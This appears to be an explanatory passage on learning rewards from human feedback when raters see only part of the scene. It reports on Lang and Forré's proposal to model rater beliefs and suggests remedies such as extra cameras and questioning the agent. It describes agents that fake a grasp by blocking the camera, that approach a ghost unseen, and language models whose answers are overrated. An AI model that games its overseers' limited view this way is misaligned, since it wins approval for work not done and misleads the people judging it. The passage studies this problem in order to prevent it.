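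0.8 × value of a real grasp + 0.2 × value of a fake one = 0.8

Values of 1 and 0 fit this equation, but so do 0.5 and 2, which would reward the robot more for faking a grasp than for making one. Further choices based on the same picture cannot distinguish between these pairs. The ambiguity disappears if the rater also sees other views where the chance of a real grasp differs, because each one adds an equation.

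Lang and colleagues tested whether accounting for the rater's beliefs improves training, using four versions of their software examples and a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour in all four. Accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the feedback hadn't fully determined the reward. They also proved that when the feedback does determine the reward, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned values.

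Nobody can list a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events in a kitchen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore suggests describing those beliefs by a few features that people care about, such as whether the hand holds the ball. If the designer knows that the rater mistook a hand blocking the camera for a grasp, the rater's approval can count in favour of grasping instead of blocking the camera. The paper proposes using large pretrained models to help represent these beliefs, but it is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal on a robot.

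Later experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond one camera angle. Lang and Forré describe a test in which a simulated overseer couldn't see whether an agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. They also cite a study in which real people with limited time or expertise came to overrate language models' answers and programs.

For robots, the cheapest remedy is often to give the rater a better view, by adding a second camera or letting the rater walk round the table. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many cheap judgements based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on a full view, or letting raters question the agent about what it did. More footage of bad behaviour helps only if the labels are right, since a fake grasp that raters approved would enter the dataset as a success.

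The feedback format also affects how easily a fake grasp goes unnoticed. A person who demonstrates a grasp by guiding the arm by hand can feel whether it holds the ball, so the recording is unlikely to contain a fake one. Someone who steers the robot through the same single camera can't feel this. Takeovers offer little protection, because a supervisor who believes the hand is holding the ball has no reason to step in. A method that treats the lack of a takeover as approval would then reward the fake grasp.
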